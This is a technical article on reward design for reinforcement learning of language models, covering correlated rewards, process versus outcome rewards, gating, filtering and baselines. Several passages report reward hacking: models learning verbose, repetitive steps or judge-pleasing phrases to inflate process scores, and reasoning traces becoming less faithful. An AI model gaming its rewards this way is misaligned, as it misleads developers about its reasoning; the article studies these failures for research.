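Adding the residual back to $A_1$ still reweights the two rewards, and by much more than the checklist reward does. With a correlation of 0.5, the sum is $0.42A_1 + 1.15A_2$, so the second reward has 2.7 times the weight of the first. Above a correlation of 0.71, the weight on the first reward becomes negative. In an experiment with Qwen3-4B on chat prompts, Xia and colleagues found that their method did better than training on one reward or adding the rewards unadjusted. The change in weights may explain some of that gain.

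**Whitening.** Whitening transforms a set of scores so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, used it to train LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. After normalising each reward, they calculate

$$A_{\text{sum}} = \mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1/2} \mathbf{A}$$

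where $\mathbf{A}$ lists a response's normalised rewards, $\Sigma$ is a running estimate of their covariance matrix, and $\mathbf{1}^\top$ adds up the results.

Take a response with normalised rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, and suppose the two rewards have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. Whitening changes the values to 1.22 and 0.09. Their sum is 1.31, which is 0.82 times the original sum of 1.6. The same factor applies to every response, because with two equally weighted rewards the formula reduces to

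$$A_{\text{sum}} = \frac{A_1 + A_2}{\sqrt{1 + \rho}}$$

Whitening makes the individual scores uncorrelated, but their sum ranks the responses exactly as before. In a run with several kinds of task, whitening can still change how much each kind counts, since the correlations differ between tasks.

Three of the four task types in the LongCat-Flash experiment had two rewards. The fourth, general writing, had three, so whitening could change the balance between them. In a test on a smaller model, Bai and colleagues added only whitening to GDPO, a method that normalises each reward separately before adding them. The score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 78.56 to 81.33, and the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems from 58.54 to 60.31. Scores on five other tests changed by 1.2 points or less, and one of them fell. Instruction following and mathematics each had two rewards,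 so their gains probably reflect the balance between tasks, differences in variance, or chance.

On LongCat-Flash, the complete method scored 76.1 percent on the hard section of ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, against 65.8 percent with GRPO. On WritingBench it scored 87.63 percent against 84.12. It did slightly worse than GRPO on GPQA, a science test, and on one coding test. The complete method also normalises each reward differently, so these results do not show how much of the difference comes from whitening.

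Unequal weights make whitening riskier. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, proved that whitening two rewards with weights $a > b > 0$ gives the less important one a negative weight whenever

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

This happened in a mathematics experiment with weights of 1.0 for accuracy and 0.3 for format. The threshold correlation for those weights is 0.55, but the actual correlation was about 0.98, and whitening changed the weights to 2.94 and −2.01. Training then discouraged correct formatting, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

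For weights of 0.9 and 0.05, as in the checklist reward, the threshold is only 0.11 if the two scores have similar spreads. At a correlation of 0.5, whitening would change the weights to 0.99 and −0.21, and the model would learn to reason worse. Whitening therefore seems a poor substitute for the surplus, at least with weights this unequal.

Olaleye and colleagues also tested whitening, which makes rewards less redundant, on tool calling, where a model learns to operate other software. Whitening raised the average training reward over GDPO by 3.8 percent with three rewards and 3.9 percent with four. Accuracy on new examples did not improve in either case, and with four rewards it was 0.03 lower.

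**Correlation-based scaling.** Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, leave the sum of the rewards alone and change what the program divides it by:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_l (R_{l,i} - \bar{R}_l)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}}}$$

$R_{l,i}$ is reward $l$ for response $i$, $\bar{R}_l$ is that reward's group mean, and $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between rewards $l$ and $m$ within the group. For two rewards, the denominator is $\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}$, which is 1.41 when the rewards are uncorrelated and 2 when they are identical, so a group with redundant rewards has less influence on training.

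Hu and colleagues prove that their formula changes only the size of each group's update, not its direction, because all responses in a group share the same denominator. They point out that duplicating a reward does not double the advantage. This is also true of ordinary GRPO, where duplication doubles both the numerator and the standard deviation.

A seven-billion-parameter model trained on coding problems with the method solved 24.12 percent of a set of LeetCode problems, compared with 15.79 percent with GRPO and 16.23 percent with GDPO. Average results across four coding benchmarks were also better at all four model sizes. On a test of whether software agents do their jobs while resisting malicious instructions, another seven-billion-parameter model scored 47.88 percent with the method and 31.38 percent with GRPO.

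Correlation may not be the main reason for these gains. In a simpler run with only two rewards, one for running without errors and one for passing all tests, about 94 percent of programs ran while the pass rate rose from 36 to 54 percent. With those averages, Hu and colleagues' formula gives a correlation that rises from 0.19 to 0.27, which would shrink the advantages by only about 3 percent. Unlike GRPO and GDPO, the training program also no longer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is a larger change. Testing a system that omits this division and ignores correlation would show which change matters.

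Dropping it would help the checklist reward in tied groups. If C and D were the only two responses, the correlation-based denominator would give them advantages of about +0.006 and −0.006 instead of +1 and −1, so a small bonus would produce only a small advantage.

**Down-weighting.** Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, trained a medical model for the Chinese company Alibaba with many rewards, including ones for honesty, helpfulness and formatting. They multiply the weight of each reward $k$ by

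$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} |\rho_{kj}|}$$

When two rewards have a correlation of 0.5, both weights shrink to two thirds and their balance stays the same. The factor becomes useful with a third reward. If two rewards have a correlation of 0.9 and a third is unrelated to either, the factors are 0.53, 0.53 and 1, so the two near-duplicates together count about as much as the third reward. *MatrixReward* (2026) also gives a lower weight to criteria that rate the same responses similarly, and combines this with a judgment of each criterion's importance.

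Senior physicians compared answers to 100 hard medical questions without knowing which system had written them. They preferred Xu and colleagues' method in 32 cases and the comparison system, designed to make all rewards contribute equally, in 15. The rest were ties. Severe errors fell from 21 to 9. The method also gives more weight to rewards on which the model does badly or seems unsure, so the redundancy factor accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers removed that factor alone, the honesty score improved more slowly and practicality declined late in training.

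Because the formula uses absolute values, it also reduces the weights of negatively correlated rewards. If caution and helpfulness have a correlation of −0.5, both lose a third of their weight, although neither duplicates the other. The denominator in *CorrGRPO* instead falls from 1.41 to 1, so such a group counts for more.

The table applies each method to two equally weighted rewards with a correlation of 0.5.

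| Method | Result | Does the balance between the rewards change? |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, regression residual | $0.42A_1 + 1.15A_2$ | Yes, towards the second reward |
| Bai and colleagues, whitening | $0.82\,(A_1 + A_2)$ | No |
| Hu and colleagues, correlation-based scaling | Centred sum divided by 1.73 | No |
| Xu and colleagues, down-weighting | $0.67\,(R_1 + R_2)$ | No |

### Harmful overlap and useful agreement

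Whether to remove the overlap depends on what the two scores share. Suppose they share real quality, $q$, and each also has a part of its own, $u$ or $v$. If $q$, $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the correlation between the scores is 0.5, close to what Liu and colleagues measured. If $u$ and $v$ are only noise, half of each score's variance is signal, which gives each score a reliability of 0.5. Their sum has a reliability of 0.67, so a developer who wants to measure $q$ should keep the overlap.

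Now suppose $q$ is a shared bias, such as a preference for confident language. Two thirds of the variance in the sum is then bias, but the correlation is still 0.5, so we cannot tell the two situations apart from the correlation alone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judge models made such similar mistakes that they were worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the test items, which should almost never have happened if their errors were independent. Subtraction would not solve this problem for the checklist reward, because the outcome reward would still add the same bias to the total.

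Overlap can also do harm by crowding out other aspects of quality. Xia and colleagues trained a model on checklists in which some aspects had many more criteria than others. The total score kept rising, but the quality of the answers eventually declined. The score for communication style stagnated, while the part of it that the other aspects did not predict clearly fell. The model had become less concise, listing irrelevant or redundant points that satisfied more criteria. This residual helped the researchers find the problem, and they reduced it by giving each aspect equal weight. The change raised the average score on an open-ended benchmark late in training from 67.41 to 72.46.

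The process reward has a weight of only 0.05, so overlap is unlikely to help or harm much. Under the same assumptions as before, adding the process reward raises the reliability of the total from 0.50 to 0.53. Tied groups are the exception, but the outcome reward does not vary within them, so there is no overlap to remove.

Olaleye and colleagues point out that the right treatment also depends on what a developer means by the weights. If the weights state how much each score is worth in itself, the correlation needs no correction, and a developer who values clear reasoning for its own sake can give it more weight. If the scores are only indirect measures of quality, the weights should depend on how well each score predicts quality once the other is known. A developer could have people rate a sample of responses and then regress their ratings on both scores, which would give weights that account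 for the overlap. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) also addresses overlap by filtering out redundant criteria and adjusting the weights of the rest for their correlations, which made judge models more accurate.

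## What the surplus pays for, and the option of paying only for right answers

A response can get a surplus when its reasoning was good in a way the answer's score didn't reflect, because the reward model is too coarse or the model made a mistake while writing the answer. It can also get one when the trace contains features that the judge model scores highly but that didn't improve the answer. A developer would want to reinforce only the good reasoning, but the surplus can be the same in both cases.

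Liu and colleagues expect the surplus to capture good reasoning. They argue that outcome rewards give too little credit to useful reasoning patterns that the model discovers while exploring. For example, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Posterior-GRPO* that a program can follow sound logic and still fail because of a missing import statement.

Wrong solutions in mathematics are a more awkward case. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they often contain several correct steps, which raise their average process score. If nine steps score 0.9 and one fatal step scores 0.1, the average is still 0.82. A checklist average can also stay high despite a fatal gap, and the surplus would then reward reasoning that should have failed.

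Resampling could help distinguish an unlucky answer from reasoning that did not help. Ye and colleagues estimate the value of a reasoning step by having the model finish the solution eight times from that point and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A developer could similarly keep a high-surplus trace, sample eight new answers from it and score them. If most are good, the original answer was unlucky. If all are as poor as the original, either the trace does not help or the reward model cannot detect the benefit, and people would have to compare the answers. Doing this for all 1,024 responses in a batch would take 8,192 extra answers, so it makes more sense as an occasional audit.

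### The informativeness principle

Economists have a general argument for paying for a second signal. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an employer who cannot see a worker's effort $a$, only a payoff $x$ that depends on effort and luck. Holmstrom asked when pay should also depend on another signal $y$ that the employer can observe, such as a supervisor's report.

Let $f(x, y; a)$ be the probability, or probability density, of payoff $x$ and signal $y$ when effort is $a$. The signal is uninformative if

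$$f(x, y; a) = g(x, y)\,h(x; a)$$

for some functions $g$ and $h$. Effort appears only in $h$, which does not contain $y$. So once the employer knows the payoff, the signal reveals nothing more about effort. Holmstrom proved that a contract using $y$ can make both parties better off if and only if this equation fails. Even a very noisy signal passes the test, provided it costs nothing to collect and use.

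A small example shows how the condition applies to reasoning. Suppose a model reasons carefully half the time. Careful reasoning leads to a good answer 80 percent of the time, and careless reasoning does so 40 percent of the time. The judge gives a high mark to 90 percent of careful traces and 30 percent of careless ones, whether or not the answer is good. The table gives the probability that the reasoning was careful.

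| | Answer known, mark unknown | High mark | Low mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 67% | 86% | 22% |
| Poor answer | 25% | 50% | 5% |

The mark adds information about care here, even though high marks and good answers tend to occur together. It would add none if the judge gave high marks after 90 percent of good answers and 30 percent of poor ones regardless of care. After a poor answer, the probability of care would then be 25 percent whether the mark was high or low.

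This supports using the process reward, but not the subtraction. In the example, a high mark triples the odds of careful reasoning, from 2:1 to 6:1 after a good answer and from 1:3 to 1:1 after a poor one. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, so there is no reason to reward a high mark more when the answer is poor, as the surplus does. Holmstrom's formula for optimal pay leads to the same conclusion. When the signal and the payoff are independent at each level of effort, the formula adds a term for the signal to a term for the payoff, then adjusts for the worker's attitude to risk.

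Holmstrom also warns that an informative signal may not improve a contract if the employer can choose only from a limited class of contracts, such as linear ones. The checklist reward is limited in this way because it uses one fixed weight and one running ratio for all prompts.

Two other assumptions fit language models poorly. Holmstrom's worker dislikes risk, and a better signal helps because it lets the employer reward effort while making pay depend less on luck. A language model has no income to protect. The nearest equivalent is noise in the training updates, which a better signal would reduce. The proof also covers only small changes in effort, which is known as the first-order approach. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) replaces the condition with one that also covers larger changes.

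### Signals that the worker can fake

The most important assumption here is that the worker chooses only how much effort to make. The signal then depends on effort and chance, so the worker can improve it only by working harder. A language model, however, writes the text that the judge reads, so training can raise the mark without making the reasoning more careful.

In the example, suppose training teaches the model to include phrases that earn careless traces a high mark 90 percent of the time. A poor answer with a high mark then has a 25 percent chance of having come from careful reasoning, the same as if the mark were unknown. A signal can therefore be informative when a developer first tests it and become worthless because training rewards it.

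*Optimal Contracts with Performance Manipulation* (Beyer, Guttman and Marinovic, 2014) later extended the theory to a manager who can distort reported earnings at a cost. Under the best contract, pay still depends on the report, but less than it would if the manager could not distort it. This supports giving the process reward a small weight, such as the 0.05 in the checklist reward, though a small weight gives little protection when answers tie.

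Manipulation can also make a signal more accurate. Povel and Strobl (2019) found that a firm may benefit from letting hard-working managers turn a falsely bad signal into a good one. Something similar could happen if careful reasoners learned to explain themselves more clearly. In the example, if careful traces always earned a high mark and careless ones still earned it 30 percent of the time, the chance that a high mark after a poor answer came from careful reasoning would rise from 50 to 53 percent. The benefit depends on marks being harder to improve for careless traces than for careful ones.

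Another problem arises when workers have several tasks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), published when Holmstrom shared the economics prize, describes his later work with Paul Milgrom on this problem. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, they may neglect creativity and independent thinking, which are harder to measure. Weak incentives, or even a fixed salary, can then be better than strong ones. A checklist could similarly shift a model's reasoning towards mentioning considerations instead of working through them.

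### Paying for reasoning only when the answer is right

The opposite design withholds the process reward unless the answer succeeds. In *Posterior-GRPO*, which trains models to write code, the total reward is

$$R = R^f + R^o + R^o R^t$$

$R^f$ is 1 for the correct format, $R^o$ is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise, and $R^t$ is a process reward between 0 and 1. The process reward is multiplied by $R^o$, so it counts only when every test passes. Among correctly formatted answers, wrong ones all receive a total reward of 1 and right ones receive between 2 and 3, so good reasoning can never raise a wrong answer's reward above a right one's.

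Suppose a model samples four programs for one task, and the one with sound reasoning but a wrong answer fails only because it is missing an import. In the table, the formatting is correct, and the gate and the checklist formula use the same process rewards.

| | Right answer, sound reasoning | Right answer, weak reasoning | Wrong answer, sound reasoning | Wrong answer, weak reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
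| Process reward | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Total reward, gated | 2.900 | 2.400 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Advantage, gated | +1.27 | +0.68 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Total reward, surplus | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.145 | 0.110 |
| Advantage, surplus | +1.00 | +1.00 | −0.96 | −1.04 |

The gate discourages the program with the missing import and the one with weak reasoning equally, while the surplus discourages the first slightly less. Among right answers, the gate gives better reasoning a higher reward, but the surplus makes no distinction because a right answer already earns the maximum total of 1.

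The gate and the surplus differ most when all the programs are right or all are wrong. When all are right, only the gate gives the model something to learn from, so it refines reasoning on problems the model can already solve. When all are wrong, only the surplus gives it something to learn from, which could help with problems it cannot yet solve, provided the process reward is reliable there.

Removing the maximum would not make the surplus work with pass-or-fail scores. A wrong answer has an outcome reward of 0, so any non-negligible process reward gives it the highest permitted ratio, 5. The four ratios in the example average about 2.8, so a right answer would need a process reward above that to earn a bonus, but the highest possible is 1. Liu and colleagues designed their formula for graded scores, which allow good answers to earn a surplus too.

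Fan and colleagues tested the gate on a seven-billion-parameter coding model, sampling eight responses per problem. The original model averaged 50.4 percent across several coding benchmarks. Training on test results and format raised this to 54.9 percent, and adding the gated process reward raised it to 57.4 percent. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the score rose from 58.5 to 68.3 percent on easy problems but stayed at 9.7 percent on hard ones.

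In mathematics, the average over three benchmarks rose from 48.0 to 51.5 percent. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 26.7 to 33.3 percent. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so that rise equals two more correct answers.

Fan and colleagues trained a model to provide the process reward. They had a larger model write a reasoning trace for each programming problem, then produce an improved version and a deliberately worsened one. The reward model learned to rank the three. On 187 new pairs of good and flawed reasoning, it chose the good one 58.3 percent of the time, the same as GPT-4-Turbo. Guessing would score 50 percent.

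It is surprising that such a weak scorer helped so much. It may be better at comparing responses from the model in training, or it may help mainly by creating differences in reward within groups where every answer is right. Assigning random process rewards to right answers would test the second explanation.

Fan and colleagues also tried a softer gate, which multiplied the process reward by the share of tests passed. If a program passed eight of ten tests and its reasoning scored 0.9, the reasoning would earn 0.72 instead of nothing. Over the first 500 training steps, this version consistently did worse on LiveCodeBench than the strict gate. They attribute this to the model exploiting unreliable scores for reasoning behind faulty code. If they are right, the surplus is more open to this exploitation than the softer gate, because it gives the same reasoning a larger reward as the answer gets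 worse.

A stricter gate can also withhold the reward for a right answer. *SAIL-RL* (2025) trains models that work with images and text to decide whether a question needs reasoning. It multiplies the scores for that decision, the reasoning and the answer, and gives the product 90 percent of the weight in the total reward, so a lucky guess on a hard question earns only the format reward. This guards against rewarding bad reasoning, but a mistake by the reasoning judge can cancel the reward for a correct answer.

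### Using the process score as a filter

Ye and colleagues use the process score to choose which responses the model trains on, but the reward depends only on the outcome. Their program samples more responses than it needs, separates right answers from wrong ones, and ranks each set by average step score. It keeps the right answers with the highest scores. One version chooses among the wrong answers at random, and another keeps those with the lowest scores. The program aims for equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

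If the second version kept two of the four responses in the earlier example, it would keep the right answer with sound reasoning and the wrong answer with weak reasoning. It would drop the program with the missing import, so training would neither reward nor punish the reasoning behind it. This seems sensible when the two scores disagree and nobody knows which to believe.

The researchers trained three models on mathematics problems. They compared the filter with using the outcome reward alone and with adding the process reward to it. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, in percent.

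| Model | Outcome reward only | Process reward added | Filter, wrong answers chosen at random | Filter, both sets ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Adding the process reward lowered accuracy for all three models, most for LLaMA. The process scorer came from the Qwen family, so LLaMA's text was probably less familiar to it. Ranking LLaMA's wrong answers also did more harm than good, while ranking only its right answers helped. In other tests on the Qwen models, choosing among right answers likewise mattered more than choosing among wrong ones.

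The filter needs extra computing because the program generates and scores responses that it then discards. Ye and colleagues therefore compared it with outcome-only training on the seven-billion-parameter model, using the same estimated amount of computing for both. The filter still did better, especially on the hardest problems.

### How much bad reasoning the outcome reward misses

A model can reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, a model must find the minimum number of weighings needed to identify a counterfeit among coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. It begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Those sides should weigh 3 and 8 grams, so the comparison cannot support the deductions that follow. The model still gives the correct answer, two.

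Claude, Anthropic's language model, found flawed reasoning in 26.28 percent of the correct responses in a sample of 2,000 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Dropping the half of the correct responses with the lowest process scores removed 65.88 percent of the flawed ones, compared with the roughly 50 percent that dropping half at random would have removed. The process score was therefore useful but far from decisive.

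Fan and colleagues, by contrast, say that correct code almost always follows from sound reasoning. The difference may arise because a program has to pass many tests, while a mathematics answer can be a single number that a model reaches by luck.

Even an imperfect outcome reward can teach better reasoning. Suppose a share $w$ of traces is sound, sound reasoning gives a right answer with probability $p$, and flawed reasoning does so with probability $\varepsilon$. The share of right answers is then

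$$pw + \varepsilon(1 - w) = \varepsilon + (p - \varepsilon)w$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, raising the number of sound traces by ten in every hundred produces eight more right answers. Training on answers alone therefore pushes strongly towards sound reasoning, although it also reinforces lucky guesses.

The later results are consistent with this. After training, Claude found flaws in 8 percent of the outcome-only model's correct test responses and 6 percent of the filtered model's. If those figures are comparable with the 26 percent measured before training, most of the improvement came without a process score. Step values estimated by resampling suggest a larger benefit from filtering. For problems that both models solved, the filtered model's values were 9.2 to 37.4 percent higher across all five benchmarks.

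### When training raises the process score but not accuracy

When Ye and colleagues added the process reward, the model's responses quickly lost variety and grew uncontrollably long. They conclude that the model had learned to write verbose, repetitive steps that raised its average process score. The seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy hardly changed on MATH500, a set of competition problems (81.7 percent, against 81.6 with the outcome reward alone), but fell from 20.6 to 15.2 percent on the 2024 AIME problems. Replacing the process scorer with a smaller, weaker one gave almost the same average accuracy, 47.5 percent instead of 47.3, so the scorer's size was probably not the main problem.

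The process reward in this experiment had a weight of 0.8, versus 0.05 in the checklist reward. The collapse therefore shows what can happen when a process score is weighted heavily, and a much smaller weight may avoid it. Under the checklist reward, reasoning traces grow longer while final answers stay about the same length. The longer traces could reflect more thorough reasoning or more text for the judge to credit.

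A gate prevents the model from earning process rewards with wrong answers, but the model can still game those rewards when its answers are right. In *Posterior-GRPO*, when all the answers are right, the process reward alone determines which responses training favours. A longer or more polished trace can then score higher without improving anything. The filter has a similar weakness because it repeatedly selects the highest-scoring correct traces, although Ye and colleagues saw only controlled growth in length.

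Rewarding reasoning text may also make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer, since the model can learn to write what scores well.

### Tasks without a right answer

For advice and essays, a gate would need a threshold on the reward model's score. Suppose a response earned its process reward, weighted at the usual 0.05, only if its outcome reward reached 0.6. For a trace scored 0.9, crossing that threshold would add 0.045 to the total, as much as 4.75 points of raw answer score. Noise in the reward model would determine whether many responses near the threshold received the process reward.

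Multiplying the process reward by the outcome reward avoids the jump, but it still gives some reward to the reasoning behind poor answers, as the softer gate did in the coding experiment. The coding result may not carry over to essays, because a program that fails a test is definitely faulty, while an essay with a middling score from the reward model may be better than its score suggests.

The case for a separate process reward is also stronger here. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to answers based on careful and careless reasoning, then $p$ is close to $\varepsilon$ and training on answers teaches little about how to reason. But the answer score is then a poor gate, and the developer has little to check the judge's marks against.

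## Choosing what the baseline may depend on

The baseline in the checklist reward is a multiple of the outcome reward for the response being scored. Most baselines in reinforcement learning do not depend on that response, and subtracting them reduces noise without changing what the model learns to do.

A prompt baseline, such as an estimate of how hard the question is, depends only on the prompt. A response baseline depends on the response being scored. A history baseline depends on the model's past behaviour, such as the score an older copy of the model gets on the same prompt.

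### Why a prompt baseline leaves the goal unchanged

Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $R(y)$ be the reward for that response. Training tries to raise the expected reward. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises it fastest:

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R(y) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

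The right-hand side is an average over responses, so a program can estimate it from a sample. Now subtract a baseline $b$ from every reward. This removes the following amount from the gradient:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,b\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The baseline $b$ is the same for every response, so we can move it outside the sum. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the value of $b$ does not change the expected gradient.

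Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the baseline may even be random, as long as it is independent of the response given the prompt. A program can therefore compute it from the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The group mean also includes the response's own reward, but that only scales the expected gradient by a constant.

The main alternative to the group mean is a critic, a model trained to predict the reward. A critic has to estimate how hard the prompt is, and that estimate can be wrong (*What Broke & Why*, 2026).

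A critic can, however, use information that the model in training never sees. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) lets the critic see reference solutions, grading criteria, and other responses with their rewards, but not the reward of the response it is evaluating or any later feedback on that response. In the paper's Sudoku experiment, the critic saw the solved grid while the model saw only the puzzle. In a test on predicting what programs do, the critic saw three other responses and their rewards. On that test, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean, but the critic that saw the other responses beat both.

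The proof concerns only the average direction of training, so two permissible baselines can still give very different results. When *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) replaced the group mean with a fixed baseline of 0.5, performance dropped significantly and accuracy declined late in training.

The proof also assumes that the model being updated generated the responses. In practice, a slightly different version often generates them. The program corrects for this by weighting each response or token by the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions. Han and Hu show that when a program limits these ratios, as most do, even subtracting a constant can change the expected update.

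### When the baseline depends on the response

Suppose a model can give only two responses to a prompt, X and Y, and the process reward is its entire reward. The table compares a fixed baseline of 0.30 with one equal to half the outcome reward.

| | X | Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Process reward | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Process reward minus 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
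| Process reward minus half the outcome reward | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

If the model chooses X with probability $p$, its expected process reward is $0.50 + 0.10p$, so training raises $p$. The fixed baseline lowers this reward to $0.20 + 0.10p$, but training still raises $p$ at the same rate. With the response baseline, the expected reward is $0.25 - 0.05p$, so training lowers $p$ and the model learns to prefer Y.

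*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard correction, which is to add back the gradient of the baseline's expected value. Here that value is $0.25 + 0.15p$, so its gradient is 0.15. Adding this to −0.05 restores the original 0.10.

Applying the correction to the checklist reward would defeat its purpose, because Liu and colleagues want the subtraction to change which reasoning earns a bonus. Their baseline is a response baseline and is part of the reward's definition. The proof therefore does not show that it is harmless, and a developer has to judge it by the responses it favours. X would still easily score higher under the full reward, which also includes 0.9 times the outcome reward, because subtracting the baseline only slightly reweights the two scores when both surpluses are positive.

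The running ratio $\alpha$ also depends on the response, because the program updates it with the response's own ratio before calculating the surplus. This turns out to be harmless. If $\alpha$ is the value before the update, $c$ the process reward and $o$ the outcome reward, the surplus before taking the positive part is

$$c - \left(0.99\,\alpha + 0.01\,\frac{c}{o}\right)o = 0.99\,(c - \alpha o)$$

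as long as the ratio is below its cap of 5. Including the response's own ratio therefore shrinks the surplus by 1 percent. The dependence that matters comes from multiplying $\alpha$ by the response's own outcome reward.

A baseline that depends on the response can seriously harm training when a developer only wants to reduce noise. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) predict the expected reward for a prompt from the model's internal activity as it reads the prompt and writes a response. They sample two responses and use each one to predict the other's baseline. Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 50.1 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks.

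The researchers also tried two versions with one response per prompt. Predicting the baseline from the prompt alone gave 47.5 percent, while predicting it from the response being scored gave 40.7 percent. The extra information made the baseline better at predicting the expected reward but worse for training. These baselines applied to the whole reward, so one that affects only a bonus with a weight of 0.05 should do less harm.

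Changing the goal can also help by accident. Tucker and colleagues examined the code for several earlier methods that used baselines of this kind on simulated control tasks. The code departed from the corrected formula, and the resulting bias was crucial to the methods' reported success. A response baseline therefore has to be tested experimentally to find out whether its effect is useful.

Predicting the outcome reward from the process reward, instead of the reverse, would avoid the problem. The condition applies separately to each token, so a token's baseline may depend on anything the model wrote before it. The reasoning comes before the answer, so this prediction could serve as a baseline for the answer's tokens. This would be closer to a value-added model, in which last year's test comes before this year's teaching. The baseline would reduce noise in training the answer but would not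 reward the reasoning for anything extra.

### RLP and the copy that does not think

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) use a history baseline in *RLP* (Reinforcement Learning Pre-training) to teach reasoning during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary documents.

The program picks one random position in each document and gives the model the text up to that point. The model writes several thoughts, usually 16, about what should come next. After each thought, it assigns a probability to the token that actually follows in the document. An older copy of the model assigns a probability to the same token without thinking first. The reward for a thought $c$ is

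$$r(c) = \log \frac{P_\theta(w \mid h, c)}{P_\phi(w \mid h)}$$

where $h$ is the text so far, $w$ is the true next token, $\theta$ stands for the current model's parameters and $\phi$ for the older copy's. If a thought gives the true token a probability of 0.4 and the copy gives it 0.2, the reward is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the thought lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. The method needs no answer key or judge model, so it can use almost any text.

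The program then makes the tokens of the better thoughts more likely. The same parameters write the thoughts and predict the text, but the program does not train them directly to predict the next token, as ordinary pretraining would.

The copy starts out identical to the model. After each training update, the program moves the copy slightly towards the current model:

$$\phi \leftarrow 0.999\,\phi + 0.001\,\theta$$

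The decay of 0.999 makes this very slow. After 200 updates, which is how long several of the experiments ran, the starting parameters still make up 82 percent of the average.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would fall too far behind the model to give a useful comparison, and that a fully current copy would make the reward collapse towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies. They therefore chose a copy that is updated but lags behind the model, partly to reduce reward hacking. NVIDIA's *RLP* web page also credits the moving baseline with stabilising training.

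The second argument seems too strong. Even with a fully current copy, the reward would be zero only when the thought made no difference to the prediction. The choice of copy matters much less than either argument implies, because the copy's score has no effect on training.

### Why the older copy cancels

The copy scores the true next token without seeing any of the thoughts, so its score is the same for every thought at that position. Call it $S_0$, and let $S_i$ be the log-probability of the true token after thought $i$. The reward is $r_i = S_i - S_0$, and the group's mean reward is $\bar{S} - S_0$. RLP calculates the group-relative advantage as

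$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}(r_i - \bar{r}) = \frac{G}{G-1}\big[(S_i - S_0) - (\bar{S} - S_0)\big] = \frac{G}{G-1}(S_i - \bar{S})$$

Suppose four thoughts lead to probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 for the true token. The table shows what happens when the copy's probability for that token is 0.2 and when it is 0.9.

| | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true token | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
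| Reward if the copy gives 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.00 | +0.69 | +1.39 |
| Reward if the copy gives 0.9 | −2.20 | −1.50 | −0.81 | −0.12 |
| Advantage in either case | −1.39 | −0.46 | +0.46 | +1.39 |

The rewards differ greatly, but the advantages are identical because the copy never affects them. Every individual update therefore stays the same, even when the program limits probability ratios. This is a stronger result than the general proof for baselines, which shows only that the average update stays the same.

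The lag therefore cannot prevent reward hacking, because changing the baseline does not change the advantages. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say instead that temporary or spurious gains disappear as the baseline catches up. They also say that the model cannot benefit from making the copy worse, since the model itself would have to get worse first. That conclusion is correct, but the simpler reason is that a worse copy would raise the recorded rewards without changing the advantages.

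RLP has some protection against hacking because it uses the true next token to compute the reward. The model writes its thoughts without seeing that token and cannot change the document, and confidence in the wrong token lowers the reward. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also make this argument, which holds even without the older copy of the model.

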